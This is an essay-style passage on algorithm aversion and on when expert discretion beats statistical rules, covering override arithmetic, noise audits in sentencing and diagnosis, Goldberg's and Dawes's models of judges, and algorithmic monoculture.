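Einhorn and Dawes both suggested that people reject statistical rules because they want perfect forecasts, but neither had much experimental evidence. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five experiments, with about 2,400 participants in total, to find out why people reject these rules (*Algorithm Aversion*, 2015).

In the first study, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They saw eight facts about each real past applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted how well that person had done compared with classmates. They also learned that analysts had built a statistical model from the same kinds of facts. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both,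 and the fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned a dollar.

The model was more accurate than the humans in all five experiments, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human. This also happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who forgives their own bad detour but stops trusting a GPS that suggested the same one.

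Expectations may explain part of this. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people often assumed that algorithms were nearly perfect and lost trust quickly after even a minor error. A first mistake would change their view of an algorithm much more than their view of a person, whom they already expect to make mistakes. If so, it might help to tell users in advance the error rates of both the algorithm and the people it would replace.

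The reaction also reflects a reasonable worry that an algorithm will repeat a mistake whenever the same facts come up, unless someone changes it, while a person may learn from the mistake. But the participants who saw both sets of forecasts had 15 direct comparisons to judge by, and choosing the less accurate forecaster reduced their expected earnings.

Later research suggests that the general claim that people dislike algorithms is too strong. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The two findings are compatible if people trust algorithms until they see them fail. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies that tried to reconcile them. It found that people preferred AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no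 need for personal treatment, and preferred humans otherwise. If so, patients might resist an accurate diagnostic system because they want a doctor to treat them as individuals, which was also Allport's objection.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that the aversion varies with the context, is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that found no sign of aversion when people evaluated answers to economic questions. These results mostly concern whether people prefer a human or an AI in general, rather than how they react after watching an algorithm make mistakes, so the narrower finding from 2015 may well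 still hold.

People often fail to take good advice even when they have no general dislike of algorithms. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 45% of the American public and 44% of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point did not follow correct advice from an algorithm. They may have distrusted the algorithm, but they could equally have been confident in their own first answers.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by Dietvorst's team, reports that people are willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Melton's counsellors tended to make an equation's predictions worse when they adjusted them, so allowing changes probably makes the forecasts less accurate. It may still be worthwhile if the realistic alternative is that nobody uses the algorithm.

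Some objections to algorithms are moral and don't depend on error rates. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that consumers were less tolerant of a company using an algorithm when they felt the decision involved a moral trade-off. Bail and surgery both involve such a trade-off, since someone has to set the threshold. A more accurate algorithm would not remove the objection, but an institution could partly meet it by having accountable people choose the threshold openly.

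### When beating present practice is not enough

An algorithm can make fewer errors than an institution's staff and still not be worth adopting. If c is 0.6, for example, the algorithm in the table does less harm than the human (116 against 140), but flagging nobody does less than either (100). An institution that compared the algorithm only with the human would improve a practice that it ought to stop. Stopping is possible for a screening programme, but not where the law requires a judge to decide on bail in every case.

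A change of setting can produce the same failure. Suppose a hospital uses the algorithm on patients with a base rate of 2% instead of 10%, and the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same. Of every 1,000 patients, 20 will have the bad outcome. The algorithm will catch 13 of them and needlessly flag 147 other patients. Even at the surgeons' ratio of 1/9, those needless flags do slightly more harm than the 13 catches prevent. A doctor with the same error rates as the human in the table would do even worse, so a comparison of only those two would still favour the algorithm. The hospital could avoid this by recalibrating the algorithm and flagging fewer people.

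An algorithm can also do worse than intervening on everyone. Vickers and colleagues mention a real model for deciding which men with a raised blood test result should have a prostate biopsy. It had a lower net benefit than giving all of them a biopsy, because it underestimated the risk of cancer. Vickers and colleagues therefore require a model to beat both intervening on everyone and intervening on no one before doctors use it.

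Other options are easy to overlook because nobody is selling them. A short checklist might catch as many bad outcomes as a commercial model, or the hospital might do more good by spending the money on nurses. A study showing that the model beats current practice doesn't rule out either possibility. But even if a better option exists, that isn't a reason to keep current practice, the worst of the options, in the meantime, unless adopting the model would make the better option harder to get later.

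The totals in the table also do not show who is affected by the errors. Suppose that of the 35 bad outcomes the algorithm misses, the human would have missed 20 and caught 15. Switching to the algorithm then catches 30 bad outcomes that the human would have missed, but misses 15 that the human would have caught. The net gain is still 15, but the people in those 15 cases are worse off than they would have been with the human.

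That trade might be a bad one. The loss ratio treats all missed cases as equally harmful, but the 15 new misses could be violent crimes while the 30 new catches are failures to appear in court. If the new misses are on average more than twice as harmful as the new catches, missed cases do more harm in total even though there are fewer of them, and the 15 fewer needless flags may not make up for it. The new errors may also fall mainly on one group, or recur in every court that uses the same algorithm. To find out, an institution has to compare the two sets of decisions case by case, because overall error rates don't show who would gain and who would lose.

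## The case for expert discretion

In the last example, the human caught 15 bad outcomes that the algorithm would have missed. If the human could recognise those cases in advance, an institution could use the algorithm for all the others and lose nothing. People who want experts to keep their discretion often hope for something like this, because experts see things that are never recorded in the data.

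Meehl himself supplied the best-known example. A sociologist's formula for leisure habits gives a certain professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a hip cast. It would be absurd to stick with the 90%. Formulas leave out facts like this because each one is rare, but Grove and Meehl concede that many such facts exist and that together they may affect a sizeable share of cases.

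They doubt that the example carries over to parole boards or psychotherapists. Anyone can see a hip cast, and everyone knows it keeps people at home. But a board member who thinks a prisoner's new relationship will keep him out of trouble may be wrong about how serious the relationship is and about whether relationships like it prevent crime.

### How often an override has to be right

An override is a human decision that goes against the algorithm's recommendation. In a yes-or-no prediction, an override can be right only when the algorithm is wrong. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases, and an expert overrides it in 100 of them.

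| Share of the 100 overridden cases in which the rule was wrong | Errors corrected | Errors added | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (cases picked at random) | 20 | 80 | 260 |
| 40% | 40 | 60 | 220 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 60% | 60 | 40 | 180 |

The expert in the second row is twice as good as chance at finding the rule's mistakes and still makes the results worse. To improve on the rule, an expert has to pick out cases in which it is wrong more than half the time. This gets harder as rules improve. If the rule were wrong in only 5% of cases, the expert would have to find a group in which it was wrong more than ten times as often as usual.

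The break-even point is one half only if both kinds of error are equally bad. With the surgeons' loss ratio of 1/9, switching a patient from the conservative operation to the advanced one is worthwhile if more than 10% of such patients have a malignant tumour. Switching from the advanced operation to the conservative one is worthwhile only if more than 90% of the tumours are benign. So a hospital could reasonably give surgeons a lot of freedom to override a recommendation for the conservative operation and very little to override one for the advanced operation.

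Grove and Meehl use similar arithmetic to argue that most real overrides are mistakes. When the expert and the rule agree, they are right equally often, so whichever is more accurate overall must be right more often when they disagree. Studies that compare the two seldom find the expert more accurate overall, so experts who override a rule usually do no better than the rule, and often do worse.

But as Grove and Meehl recognise, this doesn't show that experts are bad at spotting broken legs. Suppose a clinician disagrees with a formula in 200 cases. In 20 of them the clinician has noticed something like a broken leg, and is right 18 times. In the other 180 the clinician has weighed the ordinary facts badly or inconsistently, and is right only 60 times. Overall the formula wins by 122 to 78. Yet banning only the 20 broken-leg overrides would lose 16 correct predictions. The best policy would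 be to follow the formula in the 180 cases and the clinician in the 20.

Meehl took up this problem in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* Grove and Meehl cite that paper when they advise clinicians to accept that they generally do worse than the equation, and to override it only occasionally, for clear-cut reasons. In 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the broken-leg overrides from the rest.

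### Testing whether experts know more than the data

An expert can have useful private information and still predict less accurately than a rule, if noise and bad weighting outweigh the benefit. Comparing their accuracy therefore can't show whether the expert has such information. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a test for it in *Auditing for Human Expertise*.

If doctors know nothing useful beyond the recorded facts, patients with identical records should do equally well on average whether the doctors admit them to hospital or send them home. In symbols, the outcome Y is independent of the doctor's decision Ŷ given the recorded facts X. To test this, Alur and colleagues match patients into pairs with the same recorded facts. For each pair they toss a coin and, on heads, swap the decisions made for the two patients. They then count the errors across all pairs, and repeat the tosses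 and the count 1,000 times. If the real decisions produce fewer errors than almost all the shuffled ones, the doctors were probably using something outside the record.

They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. The recorded facts were the nine items in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard tally that includes blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

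In 44 of the 1,000 pairs with identical scores on all nine facts, the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. These were the informative pairs, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. None of the 1,000 shuffles did as well. One likely source of the extra information is whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous and are not part of the score.

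The same doctors were arguably less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% turned out to need it. A rule of admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have admitted 80% and caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the doctors' 99%. Per 1,000 patients, the rule would have led to roughly 50 fewer needless admissions but missed about four more cases. A hospital that considers a missed case more than about 13 times as bad as a needless admission should still prefer the doctors.

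There is some reason to be cautious about the 42 out of 44. Only admitted patients can have an urgent procedure in hospital, so the decision to admit may itself make a recorded bad outcome more likely. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist decides on the procedure, and that readmissions reveal many of the wrong discharges. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. The test also compares doctors with nine particular facts, and a new score that included blood thinners might capture much of what the doctors knew.

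Even real private information has no value for a decision it can't change. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) measures the value of a consultation by the harm it would prevent. If the model puts a woman's risk at 60%, and a specialist's examination would move the estimate to either 40% or 80% with equal probability, a surgeon using the 10% threshold will choose the advanced operation either way, so the examination is informative but has no value for this decision. For a woman at 12%, the examination might move the estimate to either 4% or 20%, again with equal probability. At 4% the surgeon should switch to the conservative operation, which reduces the expected harm from 0.107 to 0.04, counting a missed cancer as 1. Since this happens half the time, the examination prevents an average harm of about 0.033.

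Shah and colleagues then applied the idea to five radiologists and a computer model that read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. When both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the readings that most improved the prediction also tended to be the most useful for the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). When a false positive was five times as bad as a false negative, the probability needed to justify a positive diagnosis rose to 83%, which the model's estimates rarely approached. In 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition, the radiologist's reading then never changed the best action, although it contained as much information as before.

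This affects which cases an institution should send to an expert. With equal costs and enough time for radiologists to review a tenth of the X-rays, choosing cases by the expected value of the consultation raised the share of correct decisions by 8.8 percentage points. Choosing the cases where the radiologist was likely to add the most information raised it by only 4.6 points, little more than the 3.9 from choosing at random. The study counted the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer, so it partly measured how well radiologists agree with one another.

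### Averages and individuals

Some objections would remain even if a rule beat every expert on average. Allport, for example, objected that a delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of that person's life, not on how often other people reoffend. Hill, as Recht quotes him, answered that doctors also choose treatments by what they have seen happen to earlier patients, whether two or three or twenty. On this view, a doctor who ignores the statistics still relies on a rate, but one from a smaller sample.

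Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it. The doctor who recommended it replies that the patient is unique and shouldn't want to be "a mere statistic", an answer that would satisfy few patients.

They take more seriously the problem of which group a person belongs to. Meehl was 75 at the time, and an insurer could look up the death rate for white men of his age. But his damaged heart valve put him in a group with a higher rate, and his daily five-mile walk put him in one with a lower rate. Each rate is correct for its own group, so no single figure is Meehl's risk. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group that has enough cases to give a stable rate. But ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups, and the rates become less reliable as the groups shrink. Someone has to decide which similarities matter,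 and an expert may be good at this, but anyone can check afterwards whether the expert's grouping predicted better than the insurer's.

Recht objects to how predictions are checked. He describes the contest between experts and rules as "a rigged game" because once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average, the best method is bound to be a statistical one. He calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure determines which procedure is best.

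I would put the point more narrowly than Recht does.

Experts can still win when judgements are scored by averages. Alur and colleagues also counted errors over many patients, and their results favoured the doctors. Scoring by averages does rule out claims to special insight that never shows up in any count. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025) similarly argues that, although real people lack complete information and settled preferences, researchers can't learn much about human judgement without idealised models of choice as a benchmark.

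Recht has a stronger argument about what the score leaves out. Family doctors and trial judges often consider benefits that nobody records. An average also usually applies one loss ratio to everyone. Of two women with a 20% risk of cancer, one may accept more risk to avoid the advanced operation because she wants children, while the other may want the tumour dealt with once and for all. A surgeon who asks them what they want can do better for both than a fixed 10% threshold would. The surgeon can still take the 20% from a statistical model, so this supports discretion over the threshold but not over the prediction.

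Bail is different because needless detention harms the defendant, while a crime harms other people. If a court jails 100 people who each have a 30% risk, about 70 of them would have done nothing wrong if released. Some people think this is unjust however accurate the 30% is. The objection applies equally to a judge who jails the same people on a hunch.

### What a prediction leaves out

Critics also argue that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and base decisions about them on those predictions. They found 47 examples and studied eight closely, including COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants.

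One of their criticisms is that such systems rank people by risk when the decision depends on who would benefit from help. Suppose one student has an 80% risk of dropping out because of a planned move to another city, and tutoring would reduce it only to 78%. Another has a 40% risk because of poor marks, and tutoring would reduce it to 20%. A college that tutors the riskiest students first will choose the first student, even though the second would benefit more.

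Predictions also reflect what the institution already does. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that learned to rate asthma patients as lower-risk. These patients did better only because doctors tended to send them to intensive care, so a hospital that relied on the algorithm might have withdrawn the care that protected them.

Grove and Meehl argued that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help, in reply to clinicians who said their job was to change behaviour, not predict it. This is true, but choosing between treatments requires a prediction for each one, and a risk score usually provides only one number. Kleinberg and his co-authors thought that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to take an umbrella, where one number, the chance of rain, is enough. Wang and colleagues say they found none that do. For bail, whether one number is enough depends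 on what the court can do. If a judge can only jail or release, the risk of flight is most of what the judge needs to predict. If the court can also offer reminders or a lift to the hearing, it needs to know whom these would help.

Another criticism is that people often struggle to challenge an algorithm's decision. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to detect welfare fraud and wrongly accused about 30,000 parents, often because of incorrect data. The parents had no effective way to contest the accusations, and the government eventually resigned. Wang and colleagues found no satisfactory means of appeal in any of their eight cases, and they argue that providing one would use up much of the staff time the systems are meant to save.

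They conclude from these and other flaws that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. Their 2023 draft calls the category "presumptively illegitimate", while the abstract of the 2024 journal version, by Wang and colleagues, makes the milder claim that it fails "on its own terms". The evidence is uneven. They rate the support for all seven of their criticisms of a life insurance tool as partial or circumstantial.

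They also use a different standard from the one in the previous section, asking whether a system is as accurate, fair and efficient as its developers promise. A system could fail on all three counts and still be better than the officials it replaces. They accept, however, that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They also describe expert judgement as noisy, costly and biased, and their argument is not mainly a defence of experts. The alternatives they suggest include simple public categories and lotteries among qualified applicants.

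The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, in *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), argues against rejecting algorithms altogether, because judges predict crime too. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If arrests have fallen more heavily on Black people, both an algorithm and a judge are likely to reflect this, and replacing the algorithm with the judge exchanges a precise mirror for a cloudy one, in which the disparity remains but is harder to see. An article from Chicago Booth quotes a similar remark by Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, that human thought is often "the ultimate 'black box,' even to ourselves". Mayson would keep the predictions but, where possible, offer risky defendants support instead of detaining them. That would also make false positives much less harmful.

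The reply works only if people can inspect the algorithm. Anyone could check Burgess's tally by hand, but *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) points out that vendors often treat the workings of their tools as trade secrets. A judge can at least be required to give reasons, which a higher court can review. Solove and Matsumi add in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) that using machines changes the decision itself, giving more weight to facts that are easy to quantify and less to qualitative ones.

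Discretion may also be useful when an institution's aims change faster than its software. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, argues that discretion lets advisers respond to new information and new goals, but can do harm where good decisions depend mostly on accurate prediction.

Recht worries that experts who constantly defer to software may lose their skills, tire of its demands or become complacent. He cites a 2011 book by the psychologist Gary Klein for these effects and gives no measurements of his own. If he is right about skills, the rules would eventually work less well too, since someone has to notice exceptions, such as a broken leg, and make the observations that go into the formula. A short trial would miss this because the experts in it learned their trade before the software arrived.

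### What data can settle

A hospital can find out whether to let its doctors overrule an algorithm by recording each override and the reason for it, then following up the patients. Kleinberg et al., in *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, note that this is possible because every override is visible when people can overrule an algorithm. Researchers can also test whether tutoring helps the students who receive it, and whether doctors get worse at working unaided after years with a diagnostic tool.

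Data cannot settle what the loss ratio should be, or whether a court may jail someone for what similar people have done. The right to challenge a decision raises both factual and moral questions. A welfare office can count how many errors its appeals correct and how much the appeals cost. But someone who believes the state owes people a hearing before it takes their money will want to keep the appeals even if they correct very few errors.

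## How much accuracy is lost to inconsistent human judgement

The doctors who treated patients with bleeding in the gut knew something useful that the Glasgow-Blatchford score left out. Whether such knowledge makes experts more accurate than a rule depends largely on how consistently they judge similar cases.

### Bias and noise

Suppose every defendant in a group has a true risk of 30%. Five judges put the risk at 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, and a rule always puts it at 36%. The judges are right on average, and one is exactly right, while the rule is always 6 percentage points too high.

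To compare them, let t be the true risk, j a judge's estimate and m the average of all the estimates. Each judge's error, j − t, is the sum of two parts, (j − m) and (m − t). If we square the errors and average them over the judges, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average add up to zero. This leaves

average of (j − t)² = (m − t)² + average of (j − m)²

or, in words, mean squared error equals bias squared plus the variance of the judgements. Bias is the average error. Noise is the unwanted scatter, and its square is the variance. The judges have no bias, but their variance is (400 + 100 + 0 + 100 + 400)/5 = 200. The rule has no noise, and its squared bias is 36. It would have to be more than 14 percentage points out before the judges did better.

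In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls this equation "completely trivial" but thinks it is extremely important, because it gives noise the same standing as bias. He suspects that noise is often the larger problem.

Even a perfect estimate of 30% has an error of 0.21 when we score it against what each defendant actually does, and the equation leaves this error out. The judges' noise adds 0.02, for a total of 0.23, and the rule's bias adds 0.0036, for a total of about 0.21. Switching to the rule therefore removes only about 7% of the judges' total error.

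Squared error can also be a poor guide to decisions. If the threshold for detention is 25%, the rule correctly detains all these defendants, while two of the five judges would wrongly release them. If the threshold is one third (c = 1/2), the defendants should be released. Only two of the five judges would wrongly detain them, but the rule would detain them all.

Experts sometimes know more than the rule, like the psychiatrist whose interviews separated prisoners with a 50% risk from an equal number with a 10% risk. A rule that gives everyone 30% is wrong by 20 points each time, a squared error of 400. A psychiatrist who recognises the two groups, but whose estimates scatter as widely as the five judges' do, has an average squared error of 200 and is more accurate than the rule. If the interviews only separated men with a 35% risk from men with a 25% risk, the rule's squared error would be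 25 and the same psychiatrist would be much less accurate than the rule. So private information makes an unbiased expert more accurate than a well-calibrated rule only if the differences in risk it reveals have a larger variance than the expert's noise.

### Measuring the noise

Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divided noise into three kinds in their 2021 book *Noise*. Level noise is a difference in overall severity, as when one judge grants asylum much more readily than another. Pattern noise is a difference in how people rank cases. In The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023), Sunstein imagines one judge who is reluctant to award benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, and another with the opposite tendency. The two could approve the same share of claims and still disagree about who should get benefits. Occasion noise is variation within one person,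 who might decide the same case differently on another day. When the three are independent, their variances add up to the total noise variance.

An organisation can measure its noise by giving the same cases to many of its staff separately, which Kahneman and his co-authors call a noise audit. Nobody has to know the right answers, because the audit measures only how much the judgements differ. At one insurance company, executives expected underwriters' prices for the same customer to differ by about 10%, but they differed by about 55%.

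In 1979, interviewers for *Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) gave American federal judges 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each with seven facts, such as the offender's age and criminal record. Among the 208 judges in the analysis, differences between the cases accounted for 45% of the variance in prison time, and differences in the judges' overall severity for 21%. The remaining 34% came from interactions. At least 23 percentage points of that was pattern noise, which arose mostly because judges disagreed about how much worse robbery is than fraud. Differences between judges therefore accounted for at least 44% of the variance, about as much as differences between cases.

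The audit didn't measure occasion noise, because no judge sentenced the same case twice. It may also have exaggerated the disagreement by giving judges so few facts. *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2026) addresses this second problem using an exam for aspiring judges in Poland. All 232 candidates received the same court file of over 100 pages and had six and a half hours to write and justify a sentence, knowing that their careers depended on it. Some gave the defendant a small fine and others a long prison term. A shortage of facts or effort can't explain these results, although experienced judges might agree more, and a single case can't separate level noise from pattern noise.

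Pattern noise also appears in real courts. BI Norwegian Business School (2026) describes a study that found that a judge who is stricter on average is often not the stricter one in a particular case. So an institution can't remove this noise just by correcting for each judge's average severity.

*Noise* cites a study in which two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 state hospital patients and agreed on the illness only half the time. If each patient had one correct diagnosis, at least one psychiatrist was wrong in every disagreement, so their average accuracy was at most 75%. The book also cites research on mammograms in which some radiologists missed no cancers and others missed about half. False positive rates ranged from 1% to 64%. Some of that range could reflect different thresholds for recalling women, because radiologists who recall more will miss fewer cancers but raise more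 false alarms.

### A model of the judge that beats the judge

These audits show that people disagree, but most don't show how much accuracy is lost as a result. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, found a way to estimate this loss. He used data Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated the same 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. They worked only from the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. Each patient already had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis.

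For each psychologist, Goldberg built a model by finding the weights on the 11 scores that best reproduced the psychologist's ratings. He didn't use the diagnoses to set the weights, so each model could only imitate the psychologist. Yet 86% of the models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. The average correlation with the diagnosis was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. Even when Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues later found that a model of New York's bail judges also outperformed the judges.

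Goldberg's explanation is that a psychologist has a fairly sensible policy but applies it unreliably because of boredom, fatigue and distraction. The model keeps the policy and drops the random errors. It also drops anything useful that a weighted sum can't express, such as an informative combination of scores, so it is more accurate than the psychologist only if the random errors do more harm than this loss.

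The lens model equation, which Goldberg took from earlier work on judgement, separates these effects:

r = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Here r is the correlation between the judge's predictions and the outcomes. Re is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcomes, and Rs is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's predictions. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it measures how good the judge's weights are. C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the predictions that the sums leave unexplained, and is positive when the judge's departures from the weights tend to be right.

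A model of the judge applies the judge's weights with perfect consistency, so its correlation with the outcomes is G × Re. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Re 0.46, Rs 0.77 and C 0.08. Substituting these values into the equation one at a time shows where accuracy is lost.

| Prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
| --- | --- |
| Best weighted sum of the 11 scores | 0.46 |
| The psychologist's weights, applied consistently | 0.31 |
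| The same weights, applied as inconsistently as the psychologist did | 0.24 |
| The psychologist's actual ratings, including departures that were right | 0.28 |

Inconsistency lowered accuracy by 0.07, less than the 0.15 lost to using the wrong weights. Useful departures from those weights raised accuracy by about 0.04. The 0.07 may overstate the effect of inconsistency, because Rs falls below 1 whenever a psychologist departs from the weights, whether at random or for a consistent but mistaken reason. To separate the two, the psychologists would have had to rate the same patients twice.

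Dawes and colleagues claim that the departures are unrelated to accuracy across such studies. That is slightly too strong for Goldberg's data, where C was positive in six of the seven patient groups, though usually small.

### Why almost any sensible weights will do

Goldberg's result seems to show that experts have valuable policies which a formula can extract. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, Dawes tested this by comparing models of the judges with randomly weighted formulas. He and Bernard Corrigan put the facts on a common scale and fixed the direction of each weight, so that better grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. They then drew the sizes of the weights at random 10,000 times for each data set. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

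| What was predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
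| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

The models beat the judges every time, by between 0.03 and 0.17. This gap roughly measures the accuracy people lost by applying their own weights inconsistently, minus any accuracy they gained by departing from those weights. But random weights did about as well as the models in two of the studies of people and clearly better in the other two. The experts helped by knowing which facts mattered and in which direction, but their views on how much each fact mattered added little or nothing.

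Random weights work because formulas that use the same facts in the same directions tend to agree. If X and Y are two unrelated facts on the same scale, the totals 2X + Y and X + 2Y have a correlation of 0.80. Equal weights beat the average random formula because they are, in effect, an average of all the random formulas, which cancels out their peculiarities. Equal weights also beat weights fitted to past cases in three of the four comparisons, which is consistent with Einhorn's argument about small samples. In the fourth, which used Goldberg's 861 patients, fitted weights were clearly better.

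Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of experts predict better than the experts. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them 72%. When Goldberg rescaled some very skewed financial ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat their officers. A model of an expert can therefore fail if someone builds it carelessly. A single ratio, assets to liabilities, predicted best and was right for 80% of the firms.

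### When disagreement isn't error

The error equation needs a true value, such as a 30% risk, but a criminal sentence may not have one. Clancy and colleagues also asked the judges to choose the aim of each sentence from deterring other people, deterring the offender, rehabilitation, incapacitation and retribution. A majority chose the same aim in only four of the 16 cases. If one judge wants to rehabilitate a young robber and another wants to deter others, they can agree on every prediction and still choose very different sentences.

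The sentencing audits therefore measure unequal treatment, not lost accuracy. Unequal treatment may be reason enough to act, since defendants can fairly complain if their sentence depends on which judge was free that morning, even if each judge's philosophy is respectable. But the remedy is for a legislature or sentencing commission to choose the aims of sentencing, and predicting reoffending more accurately would not settle what those aims should be.

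Differences in values can't explain all the disagreement between judges. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie report experiments with over 600 trial judges in three countries. They found that judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years, a difference that no theory of punishment justifies. An audit could separate error from differences in values by asking each judge for the probability of reoffending as well as the sentence. Differences in the probabilities given for the same case would be error. If judges gave the same probability but different sentences, they would be disagreeing about aims or thresholds.

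### Averaging people instead of replacing them

Even where the scatter is pure error, an institution can reduce it without an algorithm by averaging several judgements. The five judges' errors in the first example happen to cancel, so a court that used their average of 30% would have no error and would beat the rule. If a court drew judges at random from a large pool with the same variance, the average of n judges would have an expected squared error of 200/n. That is 40 for five judges, slightly worse than the rule's 36, and about 33 for six.

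Averaging also made the psychologists' judgements more accurate. The average of all 29 ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model. Modelling the average didn't improve it, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error.

Averaging the ratings of more psychologists would not improve accuracy further, however. All the psychologists had to spread their ratings over the scale in the same way, so we can work out from the first two of those figures that the average correlation between any two psychologists' ratings was about 0.6. Averaging the ratings of just two would then give an accuracy of about 0.31, as good as modelling one. Averaging a thousand would give no more than 0.35, because the psychologists share the errors that remain. The best weighted sum reached 0.46.

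Goldberg called averaging clinicians' judgements extremely inefficient, since every clinician has to judge every case, and suggested using a model of the average judgement where time is short. A hospital could reasonably pay for two radiologists to read each mammogram, but few courts could spare six judges for each bail hearing.

Cheaper methods are meant to make individual judgements more uniform. Kahneman recommends that people score each aspect of a case separately, sticking to facts, before they form an overall view. Guidelines can also help, but people have to accept them. The United States introduced mandatory federal sentencing guidelines under a 1984 law and made them advisory in 2005. According to Kahneman, noise then returned to roughly its earlier level, and the judges were happier.

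### The same mistake in every case

An algorithm removes scatter completely, but everyone who uses it makes the same mistakes. In the example with a threshold of one third, randomly assigning defendants to the five judges would needlessly detain about 400 in every 1,000, while the rule would detain all 1,000. A second hearing under the same rule would have the same result.

Sharing an algorithm matters most when people can try several institutions. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, and their errors are independent. All five will reject only about one good applicant in 3,000. If they all switch to one algorithm that wrongly rejects just 10%, each employer makes half as many of these mistakes, but one good applicant in ten is rejected by all five.

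Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can also hurt employers. When two firms hire from the same pool using the same ranking, the second firm has to take the next name on the list, even if the ranking is wrong. An independent evaluation would have reassessed the remaining candidates. Each firm can gain by choosing the more accurate algorithm, while the two together end up with worse employees than if they had evaluated candidates independently.

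Using different algorithms may not solve the problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) found that improving individual systems rarely reduced the number of people whom every available system got wrong. In skin diagnosis, they found racial disparities in these shared failures that did not appear among human doctors.

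Human errors aren't independent either. The 29 psychologists made enough of the same mistakes to limit how much averaging their judgements could help, and employers can share a prejudice even if they don't share software. A fair comparison should therefore consider how correlated human errors are as well as how correlated algorithmic errors are, and the figure of one in 3,000 makes the human employers look better than they are.

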